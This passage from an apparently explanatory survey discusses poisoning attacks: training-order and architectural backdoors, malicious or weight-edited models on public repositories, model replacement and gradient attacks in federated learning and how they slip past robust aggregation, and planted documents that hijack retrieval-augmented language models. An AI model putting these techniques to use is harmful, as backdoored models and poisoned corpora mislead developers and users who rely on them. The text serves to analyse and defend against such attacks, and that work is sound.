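*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) exploited this in neural networks. Reordering clean data could slow training or undo what the network had already learned, sometimes in a single pass through the data. The attack could also plant backdoors by choosing clean examples whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned example. Witches' Brew also relies on matching gradients, but it alters images to do so, whereas this attack only selects and orders them.

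An attacker can also control other random choices in training. Vassilev and colleagues describe the Dropout Attack, which they classify as model poisoning through the supply chain. A common training technique switches off neurons at random, and an attacker who chooses which ones can make the model worse at recognising particular classes.

An attacker can also change the training code. The attack in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* replaces the part that calculates the loss. While the victim trains the model, the altered code adds the trigger to copies of the examples and trains the model on those as well. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model. The poisoned examples exist only briefly in memory, so inspecting the stored dataset won't reveal them.

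Changing the network's architecture, or design, is different because the backdoor need not be in anything the network learns. A programmer could add a line of code to the mail filter that delivers every message containing "qzx7", and training would not change that line. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built backdoors into network designs, and the backdoors survived retraining from scratch.

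Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, attached a small trigger-recognising network to an existing one. This is close to the simple design that Gu and colleagues considered and ruled out for BadNets, because their attacker could not add parts to the network. The attack succeeded every time without reducing accuracy on the original task. It could plant triggers for all the labels at once, and leading detection methods did not detect it.

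Two retraining experiments can separate these cases, if a defender has the data and the code. Both start from fresh random weights, and the table shows whether the planted behaviour comes back:

| What the attacker altered | Retrain on the suspect data with clean code and a clean design | Retrain on clean data with the suspect code and design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples or labels | Yes | No |
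| Stored weights | No | No |
| Order of the data, or training code | No | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes |

Of these attacks, only data poisoning is passed on when the data is shared. The others count as model poisoning in the wider sense, which includes changes to the model's code. "Training-process poisoning" would be a more exact name for attacks that change the order of the training data or the loss function.

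Architectural backdoors also show that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing F while leaving the existing weights as they were. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an attack changes the model, meaning the weights or the calculation that uses them, than whether it changes the weights alone.

### Is all data poisoning model poisoning?

Since poisoned data do their damage by changing the model, one could argue that the distinction is empty:

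1. Every successful data poisoning attack changes the model's weights.
2. Any attack that changes a model's weights is model poisoning.
3. Therefore, every successful data poisoning attack is model poisoning.

In the models discussed so far, successful data poisoning changes the weights. Some attempts change nothing that matters. For instance, three legitimate messages that contain the token but already score low leave the filter's *c* at 0.

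The claim is not true of every model, but the exception supports the argument. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained weights. It stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one, so a poisoned example becomes part of the model as soon as someone adds it.

The claim that any attack that changes the weights is model poisoning is ambiguous. It could mean that changing the weights by any means is enough. The claim then holds, but "model poisoning" becomes another name for almost any successful poisoning attack, and people would need a new term for attackers who can alter a model directly.

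It could also mean that the attacker has to control the weights, which is how Vassilev and colleagues define the term. In that case the conclusion doesn't follow. A data poisoner supplies only some of the examples, and the victim's training procedure sets the weights using the victim's other data and choice of network. This is why a data poisoner can fail on the spam message with the token and a score of 6, but someone who edits the file won't.

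In federated learning, poisoned data can under some conditions have the same effect as a malicious update, but the two attacks require different kinds of access. Attacks on a nearest-neighbour classifier also differ in the access they require. Screening new examples can stop someone who submits a bad one, but not an intruder who writes directly to the stored collection.

Someone who has only the finished model often can't tell whether an attacker changed the training data or the weights.

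### One attack, three parties

Suppose a spammer plants the three messages with the token in a public collection of mail. A software firm trains a filter on the collection without noticing the planted messages, then publishes the filter. A school then downloads it.

The spammer has carried out data poisoning against the firm. The firm can repair the filter by removing the messages and retraining.

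The school has received a compromised pre-trained model and can't make the same repair because it has no access to the firm's data. Fine-tuning on its own mail probably won't help. If none of that mail contains the token, *t* is always 0, so the loss doesn't depend on *c*, and *c* stays at 4. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors in language models survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

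From the school's point of view, this looks like model poisoning. The AI Act's wording could support that view if the school fine-tunes the filter, because the backdoor would then have entered its system through a pre-trained component. But the Act refers to attacks "trying to manipulate" such components, and the spammer was trying to manipulate a dataset. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who offer maliciously designed models, but the firm is not an attacker.

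The clearest approach is to name the attack after what the attacker altered and describe each party's position separately. The spammer's attack is then data poisoning from every party's perspective, and the school has a compromised model as a result.

If the firm planted the messages itself to distribute a backdoored filter, the attack is model poisoning instead, because the firm controls the model and uses the messages only to set *c*, as in TrojanNN. It is also model poisoning if the firm is honest and an intruder changes *c* in the published file. The school could receive the same filter in all three cases.

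If the firm published a digital fingerprint of the file, the school could use it to detect only a change that an intruder made after the firm calculated it. If the spammer or the firm planted the backdoor during training, it would already be in the file, and the school's copy would match. Until someone has examined the firm's data and training records, the school can say that the model is compromised, but not which kind of poisoning took place.

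The amended AI Act may help companies that build high-risk systems get such information, because it requires them and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the companies need to comply with the law. This requirement does not apply to components that suppliers offer to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that downloads a small, specialised open-source model may therefore have no right to learn how its developer trained it.

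### Malicious models in public repositories

Many compromised model files contain ordinary malware. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files used Pickle, a storage format that can run code when someone opens a file. Opening one of them connected the victim's computer to a server the attacker chose. The site's scanner had not flagged the files.

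Such a file can do damage before the model makes any predictions, even if the weights are sound. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this code injection and separate it from model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues seem to include it in supply-chain model poisoning, which they describe as suppliers adding "malicious code". Separating the two is more useful, because malware that steals passwords doesn't change what the model learns or outputs. A malware scanner might catch that malware, but it would find nothing to flag in *c* = 4.

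A published model can also have harmful weights even if its file contains no malware. In 2025, the engineer Shrivu Shankar released BadSeek, a demonstration based on an open coding model. He altered the model's first layer so that web pages it wrote would load a script from an address he chose. Opening the model file was harmless, but anyone who used one of those web pages would run the script. This is model poisoning, and like TrojanNN, it involved retraining only part of a finished network.

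In an earlier demonstration, PoisonGPT, the only trigger was the subject of the question. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open language model so that it would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded it under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The model answered other questions normally. This was targeted poisoning, similar to planting a false fact in training data but done by editing the weights.

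Attackers may even be able to use a model's correct name instead of a misspelt one. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that someone could register the abandoned name of a Hugging Face account and publish a different model at the old address. Software that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement. Taking over the name is a way to deliver the replacement, which could contain malware, a backdoor or both.

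Someone can also remove a model's safety training for their own use. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention, and Kiribuchi and colleagues list it separately as adversarial fine-tuning. It changes the weights, but the person who changes them knows and wants the resulting behavior. If they publish the result as the original, safe model, the people who download it are in the same position as the school.

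## Malicious updates in federated learning

Federated learning gives outsiders a way to change a model, because the server builds the model from updates that participants send. A malicious participant can falsify the data behind its update or write the update directly. Researchers disagree about how much the second method adds to the first.

### One round of training

In each round, the server picks some participants and sends them the current shared model. Each participant trains it further on its own data, such as messages typed on a phone, and sends back either the updated weights or just the changes. The server combines these into a new shared model for the next round.

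The usual way to combine them is federated averaging, which Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, write as a weighted average:

Θ_new = Σ α_i Θ_i / Σ α_i

Θ_i is the set of weights participant *i* returns, and α_i is how much that participant counts, usually in proportion to its number of training examples.

Suppose ten organisations train the toy mail filter this way and share only their thresholds, which are averaged with equal weight. Their mail is similar, so each arrives at 5, and the average is 5. If one submitted 6.5 instead, the average would rise only to 5.15. Averaging reduces every participant's influence to a tenth, including an attacker's.

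### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can undo this shrinkage by exaggerating its update. They write the server's step as

G_new = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

G is the current shared model, L_i is the model that participant *i* returns, *n* is the total number of participants and η is a setting that controls how far one round moves the shared model. The attacker wants G_new to equal a model X of its own. Late in training, the honest participants' changes roughly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and solve for what it has to submit:

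L_attacker ≈ (n/η)(X − G) + G

For the mail filter, G is 5, *n* is 10 and η is 1. To move the shared threshold to 6.5, the attacker submits 10 × 1.5 + 5 = 20. The average of nine 5s and one 20 is 6.5.

An attacker who can only falsify its mail can't do this. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10. The attacker's own threshold is midway between two averages of such scores, so it can't exceed 10, whatever the messages. If the attacker submits 10 in every round while the other nine submit 5, the shared threshold rises to 5.5 and stays there.

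Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on an image classifier with 100 participants and a next-word predictor with about 83,000. They used semantic backdoors, one of which made the classifier label green cars as birds. A single malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without changing accuracy on the main task. Poisoned data alone had no such effect in one round.

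Data poisoning worked when the attackers controlled enough participants. In the image task, they needed 20% of participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%. In the word task, model replacement reached an average success rate of 50% with 0.01% of participants, or about eight people, while data poisoning needed 2.5%.

Honest participants gradually undo the damage. Suppose each organisation starts from the shared threshold and moves only halfway towards 5 in each round. If the attacker then behaves honestly, the threshold falls from 6.5 to 5.75 and then to about 5.4. A backdoor lasts longer if honest data seldom changes the weights it depends on. For example, a word-prediction backdoor with a rare trigger sentence tends to last because participants mostly update the weights for words in their own text. Even one of the weaker word-prediction backdoors lasted more than 20 rounds.

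### A mislabelled sandal

Bhagoji and colleagues compared the two methods on an attack without a trigger. Ten participants trained a shared model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes. One tried to make the model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker.

First, they added 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled "sneaker", to that participant's data. This did not change how the shared model classified the sandal, although earlier work had caused similar errors with about 50 poisoned examples when all the data were in one place. Then they had the participant train towards the false label and multiply the resulting change to the model by ten. By the fourth round, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with 99% confidence, and it still classified other pictures well.

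The update from the 1,000 false copies also contained the participant's ordinary training, and multiplying all of it made the shared model worse overall. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore boosted only the malicious part. They argue that boosting the whole update, as model replacement does, fails if the shared model is still far from fully trained. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that the boosted attack on the sandal has to be repeated in every round, while model replacement can work in one.

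### Aggregation rules that resist outliers

A threshold of 20 among nine 5s is easy to spot. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits what unusual updates can do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, describe many such rules. The table applies some of them to the mail filter:

| Rule | What the server does | New threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
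| Plain averaging | Averages all ten submissions | 6.5 |
| Norm bounding | Shrinks any change larger than a limit, here 2, then averages | 5.2 |
| Median | Takes the middle value, separately for each weight | 5 |
| Krum | Uses the one update that lies closest to its neighbours | 5 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best | 5 |

Krum gives each update *g_i* a score,

*s*(*i*) = Σ ‖*g_i* − *g_j*‖²

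where the sum runs over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates nearest to it and *f* is the number of attackers the server expects. With ten participants and one attacker, that means the seven nearest. An honest 5 has seven identical neighbours and scores 0, while the attacker's 20 scores 7 × 15² = 1,575. Krum picks the lowest score.

Real participants differ from one another, so an attacker can hide among them. If the honest thresholds ranged from 4 to 6, a malicious 6 would look normal. Bhagoji and colleagues trained their malicious update to stay close to the average of the others, and Krum selected it in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker also needed much less boosting against Krum, because Krum uses one update at full strength instead of averaging. The attacker needed no boosting against the median, and the shared model misclassified the sandal with close to 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

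These rules were designed to guarantee that training still produces a working model when some participants misbehave, and a model that misclassifies one sandal still meets that standard.

Robust rules can also conflict with privacy. Individual updates reveal something about the data used to compute them, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that such a server can't look for unusual updates or find out who sent them.

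### Is data poisoning just weaker model poisoning?

Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that, in federated learning, model poisoning "subsumes" data poisoning with false labels. The general argument goes like this:

1. A participant who controls its own update can calculate the update that any false dataset would produce, and send that.
2. It can therefore do anything that a data poisoner in the same position can do.
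3. It can also send updates that no dataset would produce.
4. Data poisoning is therefore a special, weaker case of model poisoning.

The first two steps are sound, but the third depends on the model and on what data the attacker may use. If mail scores had no upper limit, the attacker could supply legitimate messages that average 14 and spam that averages 26, and honest training would give a threshold of 20. Even if data poisoning cannot produce some updates, it might still lead to the same final model through different updates.

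Even if the argument succeeds, the two attacks still require different kinds of access, which is a reason to keep the two names apart.

### When false data are just as powerful

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions the data poisoner loses nothing. ("Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for participants who may behave arbitrarily.) They study personalised federated learning, in which each user *n* has a model θ_n of their own and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimises

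Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + Σ R(ρ, θ_n)

The first sum measures how badly each user's model, θ_n, fits that user's data, D_n. The second penalises the distance between each user's model and the global model, ρ, using a penalty such as R = λ‖ρ − θ_n‖², where a larger λ keeps the models closer together. In each round, each user sends the server the gradient of their own penalty with respect to ρ, and the server moves ρ in the direction opposite to the sum of these gradients.

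A malicious user can cheat at three points:

- **Data poisoning:** the user makes up a dataset and carries out every other step honestly.
- **Model attack:** the user fixes their own model at a value of their choice and reports honest gradients for it.
- **Gradient attack:** the user reports any gradient they like in each round, provided that some local model could have produced it.

According to the theorem, if a user can steer the global model to a target with a gradient attack, they can also get it as close to that target as they like with data poisoning, and vice versa. The theorem assumes that the users' losses are convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum. It also assumes that the gradients the attacker reports converge, that the server's step size is constant, and that the penalty is of a suitable kind, such as the squared distance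 above. Finally, any user who supplies enough data consistent with a preferred model must, with high probability, get back a local model very close to it, whatever the other users supply.

The proof turns a gradient attack into a model attack and then into a dataset. In the mail filter, suppose nine users have so much mail that their own thresholds stay at 5, and the attacker wants a global threshold of 6.5. With the squared penalty, each honest user reports a gradient of 2λ(6.5 − 5) = 3λ at 6.5, for a total of 27λ. To hold the global threshold there, the attacker has to keep reporting −27λ. A user whose own threshold is θ would honestly report 2λ(6.5 − θ), which equals −27λ when θ is 20, the same number as in model replacement. The attacker then needs only enough mail consistent with a threshold of 20 for training to produce that threshold, and with it the required gradient.

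The opposite direction is simpler, because a false dataset leads to a particular series of gradients that the attacker could have reported directly.

If scores stop at 10, the last step of the proof fails because no mail is then consistent with a threshold of 20. The filter therefore doesn't meet the condition that users can recover any model they prefer. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear regression, which predicts a number, and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, do meet it, even with inputs of limited size.

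The theorem leaves open how much data the attacker needs. In linear regression a single example is enough, but its magnitude grows with the number of users, so a basic outlier check could catch it. Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the attack on a simple classifier of MNIST digits, with ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. The attacker's goal was to make the global model classify every digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. The researchers computed a gradient attack, converted it into a local model and used that model to label 2,000 crafted images. These lay close to the borders between classes, where labels give the most information about a model. The global model learned the false labels, although the attacker had supplied only about 3% as many images as the honest users combined.

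The 2,000 images contained pixel values that no real image file could have. A version with valid pixels was equally effective but needed far more images.

Changing the penalty R from the squared distance to the plain distance gave good protection. No user can then report a gradient larger than λ, and the gradient attack on the digits failed. In the mail example, the global threshold becomes the median of the users' thresholds, which stays at 5 whatever the attacker submits. The theorem still holds with this penalty, but both attacks become weak.

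### Imitating a malicious gradient with images

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. Their losses are not convex, and swapping two neurons changes the weights without changing what the network computes, so a user's data can't determine a single preferred set of weights. The theory covers at most the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, investigated neural networks by experiment. They used gradient inversion, a technique that other researchers had developed to reconstruct people's private training images from the gradients those images produced. Bouaziz and colleagues start from a malicious gradient, *g*_attack, and look for images that would produce it. In simplified form, they choose *p* images *x_i* and labels *z_i* to minimise

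‖(1/p) Σ ∇L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i) − *g*_attack‖²

Witches' Brew also matches gradients, but its attacker crafts the poison once, before training. Here the attacker makes new poison at every training step, using the network's current weights. This attacker also knows how the training procedure combines and applies gradients, and has some data similar to the training set. They can't see the honest examples in the current batch.

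The most effective malicious gradients came from an attack called Little is Enough, which shifts each number in a typical honest gradient by a modest multiple of its standard deviation. Bouaziz and colleagues used it against a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with images that had valid pixel values:

| Training method | Share of poison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary gradient descent, plain averaging | 1% | Training broke down in three of four runs, with accuracy falling to chance |
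| Ordinary gradient descent, Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% | 5% | Multi-Krum let through about 91% of the poison, and accuracy fell drastically |
| Adam, plain averaging | 20% | Best accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.1% and took 22 passes through the data instead of 4 |

Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each step, which makes training less likely to go off course abruptly. But even when training used Adam, an attacker with a share of only 1% reduced accuracy to chance by submitting gradients directly. False data can therefore do as much harm as false gradients in some setups, but less reliably.

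One reason is that data can produce only some gradients. A gradient contains one number for each of the network's 1.6 million weights, and an attacker who writes the gradient directly can choose all of them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of only 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who supplies one has to accept the gradient that the network computes from it. Using more images helps, but the attacker would need over 500 in every step just to control as many numbers as there are weights, and many gradients would still be impossible to produce. Limits on the images narrow the choice further. Bouaziz and colleagues found that the attack got weaker when they required valid pixel values, and weaker still when each poison had to resemble a real image.

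*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example of how data limits the gradient. The function max(*x*, *y*) returns the larger of two numbers, and its gradient with respect to *x* is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can make it 7. The mail filter's gradient can take more values. When the filter's legitimate average is 2, a message with score *s* and the label "legitimate" contributes a gradient of 2(2 − *s*). For scores from 0 to 10, this lies between −16 and 4, but a participant who writes its own update can send −1,000.

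### How many participants could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the attackers in most of this research are unrealistically powerful. In leading attacks, up to 25% of participants were assumed to be malicious. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. To write their own updates, attackers have to break into each device, avoid detection and keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% of participants a realistic upper limit for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the training software.

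The attacks tested within these limits aimed to lower overall accuracy. With plain averaging, model poisoning did more damage than data poisoning, even with a tenth as many participants. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. On a dataset of shopping records, data poisoning had almost no effect, but model poisoning cut accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. With norm bounding or another robust rule, accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point on any of the three datasets tested. Large systems are hard to poison partly because the server picks only a small fraction of participants in each round, and many rounds therefore include no attacker.

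Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in federations of a few dozen banks or hospitals. They consider model poisoning unlikely there because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, so these results don't rule them out. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, the eight participants who backdoored the word predictor were 0.01% of the total, which is the realistic limit for model poisoning. Data poisoning needed 2.5%, which is 25 times its realistic limit. With plain averaging and a realistic number of attackers, the backdoor might therefore work through model poisoning but not through data poisoning.

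Farhadkhani and colleagues reject the claim that gradient attacks are unrealistic. If false data can achieve the same result, an attacker doesn't have to break into any device, and fake accounts are a cheap way to supply that data. They cite Facebook's removal of around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already dealt with mass fake accounts, and the two groups disagree mainly about this assumption. Whether it holds probably differs between a phone keyboard and a social media site that learns from what its users like and share.

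A separate problem with the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues is that it requires the current weights at every step. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already dismissed data poisoning with access to the current model, arguing that a participant with this access has broken into the device and might as well send a false update, which is a stronger attack. But Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a data poisoner can show the server its whole dataset and prove that it did the calculations correctly. If the server demands such proof, false data may be the attacker's only option.

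### Newer comparisons

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 15 attacks and 17 defences, simple data poisoning did better than the early experiments would suggest. Averaged over the defences, BadNets, which just adds mislabelled images with a trigger, succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% and 57% for model replacement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to model replacement's settings, such as the scaling factor, which have to be adjusted for each dataset and training method, whereas BadNets needs little tuning. Every participant in their simulations also took part in every round, so the data poisoners could attack each time.

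*SoK* classifies model replacement as a "hybrid" of data and model poisoning because the attacker trains on poisoned examples before scaling the update. "Hybrid" describes the technique accurately, but "model poisoning" fits the attack better, as it does for TrojanNN, because the poisoned examples never leave the attacker's device.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than an attack in which several participants submit backdoored updates over many rounds. The slower attack doesn't need special access to the training process, and spreading the backdoored updates across several participants makes them harder to detect.

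In the benchmark, defences built for one kind of poisoning also sometimes worked better against the other. Multi-Krum was designed to counter malicious updates, but on MNIST it cut the average success rate of the data and hybrid attacks from 77% to 33%. Against attacks on the updates alone, it did worse than plain averaging on MNIST, with an average accuracy of 57% compared with 62%, but better on CIFAR-10. Norm bounding, which was enough to protect against general loss of accuracy in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, hardly affected the data and hybrid attacks on MNIST, which still succeeded 76% of the time.

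Almost none of the defences worked when participants had very different data, because honest updates then differ so much that malicious ones no longer stand out. FLTrust did best against malicious updates in that situation, keeping average accuracy at around 80%. It compares each update with one the server computes from its own small, clean dataset, so the operator has to collect some trustworthy data.

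## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

A language model's training data leaves out recent events and private files, so many applications look up documents when someone asks a question and add them to the prompt. An attacker who gets a false document into the collection can change the answers without modifying the model. Researchers largely agree on how this attack works but disagree about what to call it.

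### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Answering questions this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has three steps:

1. **Index the documents.** The operator gathers a retrieval corpus, such as a company's files or a large part of the web, and cuts it into passages. An encoder, which is a separate trained model, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages about similar things get similar numbers.
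2. **Find the closest passages.** When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too. The retriever scores every passage by its similarity to the question and keeps the *k* best, often five or ten.
3. **Write the answer.** The application puts those passages into the prompt with the question, and the language model answers from them.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the result as

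answer = LLM(Q, E(Q; D))

where Q is the question, D is the corpus and E(Q; D) is the set of *k* passages that the retriever picks from D.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a text is about hotels and one for how much it is about opening dates. The question "Is the Harbour Hotel open?" becomes (3, 2). A common similarity score multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

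| Passage | Embedding | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hotel's own website | (3, 1) | 11 |
| A guest's review | (2, 1) | 8 |
| A history of the town | (1, 0) | 3 |
| A planted page about the hotel closing | (3, 3) | 15 |

With *k* = 2 and no attack, the language model receives the website and the review. The planted page ranks first, so the model receives it and the website but not the review. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a plain meaning.

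### Getting a document retrieved and believed

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever must return it for the attacker's chosen question, and the language model must produce the attacker's chosen answer when given the text. Each of their texts therefore has two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer.

Neither the repeated question nor the false story works reliably alone. On Natural Questions, a standard question set with a Wikipedia corpus, the retriever always selected texts that only repeated the question, but they produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Texts with only the false story succeeded only 69% of the time because the retriever missed about half of them.

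For the full attack, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset. The attacker could not see the corpus or query either the retriever or the language model, which was Google's PaLM 2:

| Dataset | Clean texts in the corpus | Attacker's answer given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

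These results are less surprising than the size of the corpus makes them look. For each question, the language model received only five passages, and the attacker had planted five. Between 89% and 100% of the passages it received were planted, so its input seldom contained much true text.

The later *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept that limit and wrote each text as a news-like account of why the old answer no longer holds. Their attack succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset and on which of four small language models answered. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, succeeded for 22% to 46%.

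These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2024. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the corpus was false. On MS-MARCO, where they indexed 9,139 clean passages, the attack succeeded only 61% to 63% of the time, though the questions differed too. One document can be enough, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would be enough in a corpus of millions.

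The original five-text attack still works on an undefended system. In *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded for 64% to 87% of questions with GPT-3.5 as the language model. A filter between the retriever and the language model cut this to between 3% and 14%. The filter mainly dropped passages that a second encoder grouped apart from the majority and passages that opened with a near-copy of the question. When the attackers paraphrased the question, success on Natural Questions rose to 32%.

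### Four names for one attack

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) labels PoisonedRAG "data poisoning" in its evaluation of a defence. The label makes sense in that the attacker corrupts stored data that the system later relies on.

Lu and colleagues use "knowledge poisoning" instead. They reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that change a model's weights through its training data, whereas a planted document can work without retraining. Zou and colleagues also stress that they do not poison the training data of the language model or the retriever. Among recent surveys, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge poisoning", and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses "corpus poisoning".

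The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues puts "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection and gives PoisonedRAG as an example. The report sorts attackers by what they control, so it groups someone who plants a false document with someone who hides commands in a web page.

A poisoned document can also count as an adversarial input that the attacker plants in advance. The retrieved passages are part of the language model's input, and the model's weights stay fixed, as in the formula for evasion. The attacker alters the passages instead of the question.

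Nearest-neighbour classifiers provide a better argument for the term "data poisoning" than the one about stored data. Adding a false example to such a classifier counts as data poisoning, even though it has no trained weights. A RAG system also stores items and relies on the closest ones. If the model under attack is taken to be the whole system, including the corpus, a planted document changes the model.

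Treating the language model and the corpus as separate is more useful than treating them as one model, because an operator can replace the corpus and keep the language model, or run the language model without a corpus. A nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, can't classify anything without its examples.

### Persistence, deletion and false facts

A planted document can mislead everyone whose question retrieves it until someone removes it. Xu and colleagues emphasise that such content can persist across queries and sessions. In this respect the attack resembles data poisoning more than a reworded spam message, which gets only itself delivered. However, an attack with any of the four names can persist. A sticker on a stop sign can mislead every passing car without anyone tampering with the cars' networks, and a web page with hidden commands can stay up for years. How many people a planted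 document affects also depends on who shares the corpus, since a document planted in one person's files may affect only that person.

The effect of deleting the poisoned document is a better way to tell which names fit. Once the operator removes it from the index, the retriever can't find it, and the language model answers as it did before. Deleting a poisoned example from a training set doesn't change a model already trained on it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that removing the example's influence means either retraining the model, from scratch or from an earlier saved version, or adjusting its weights. This difference counts against calling the retrieval attack "data poisoning" and fits the other three names.

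In practice, operators can reliably delete a document only if they know where all its copies are. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

The term "indirect prompt injection" fits poorly when a poisoned document contains false statements but no instructions. One text in *PoisonedRAG*, for example, reports that Tim Cook left Apple to run OpenAI, but gives no command. Bin Munir and colleagues distinguish their subject from prompt injection for this reason. Vassilev and colleagues attribute indirect prompt injection to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. But even a model that could separate the two perfectly might treat the claim about Cook as true. Filtering instructions out of third-party material, one of the defences in the NIST report, would leave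 the text unchanged.

Attackers can also plant texts that order the model to give the false answer. When Zou and colleagues did this, they succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for the false stories. Both kinds of text can reach the model by the same route. NIST's category works if it covers every attack through outside material that a model reads at inference time, but the word "injection" suggests defences that only stop commands.

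False facts pose a different problem for the adversarial-input view, because a model that repeats them may not be making a mistake. A network that misreads a stop sign with a few altered pixels is wrong, since the sign is still a stop sign. But a language model told to answer from five passages that all name Tim Cook is arguably following its instructions correctly when it names him. Xiang and colleagues point out that even people could not answer accurately from the passages alone if malicious ones outnumbered the useful ones.

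The view fits the retriever better. In a second version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker knows the encoder and adjusts the text's wording to raise its score. Zou and colleagues compare this step to finding an adversarial text. The retriever then scores the text too highly because of a weakness in its weights.

"Corpus poisoning" is the clearest of these names because it identifies what the attacker alters and covers both false facts and commands. Poisoning the corpus is an attack on the language model's inputs, so the name should not be taken to imply that any training took place.

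### One web page, read twice

Suppose a rival of the Harbour Hotel puts up a web page falsely reporting that the hotel has closed for good. A search assistant adds the page to its corpus the same day. A month later, an AI company copies the page into the training data for a new language model. The rival now has control of both training data and a resource that models read while running, which Vassilev and colleagues list as separate capabilities.

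An investigator could tell the two effects apart by asking about the hotel under four conditions:

| | Search switched off | Search switched on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained before the page appeared | No effect from the page | Possible false answer, from the retrieved page |
| Model trained on the page | Possible false answer, from the weights | Possible false answer, from either source |

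The hotel then gets the page taken down. The search assistant stops finding it after the next index update, but the AI company still has its copy, and a model trained a year later could learn from that copy.

Vassilev and colleagues note that some publishers distribute training sets as lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address on such a list and put false content there before a developer downloads the pages.

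A single false page probably does most of its harm through retrieval rather than training. If the assistant retrieves five passages, the false page supplies about a fifth of the text that the language model uses to answer. In training, it is one page among billions, and Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant their backdoors. A campaign of thousands of pages could do harm through both retrieval and training.

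If a model learned from the false page during training, a defence against the retrieved copy would also be weaker. Bin Munir and colleagues tested an optional check that first gets the language model's answer without documents, then drops passages that clearly contradict it. In their test with paraphrased questions, this check cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 15%. A model trained on the false page might already answer that the hotel had closed, in which case the check would keep the false page and could drop the hotel's own website.

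The page is therefore a data poisoning attack on the new model and a corpus poisoning attack on the search assistant. A system that uses the new model and also searches the web is exposed to both.

### Triggers in the question

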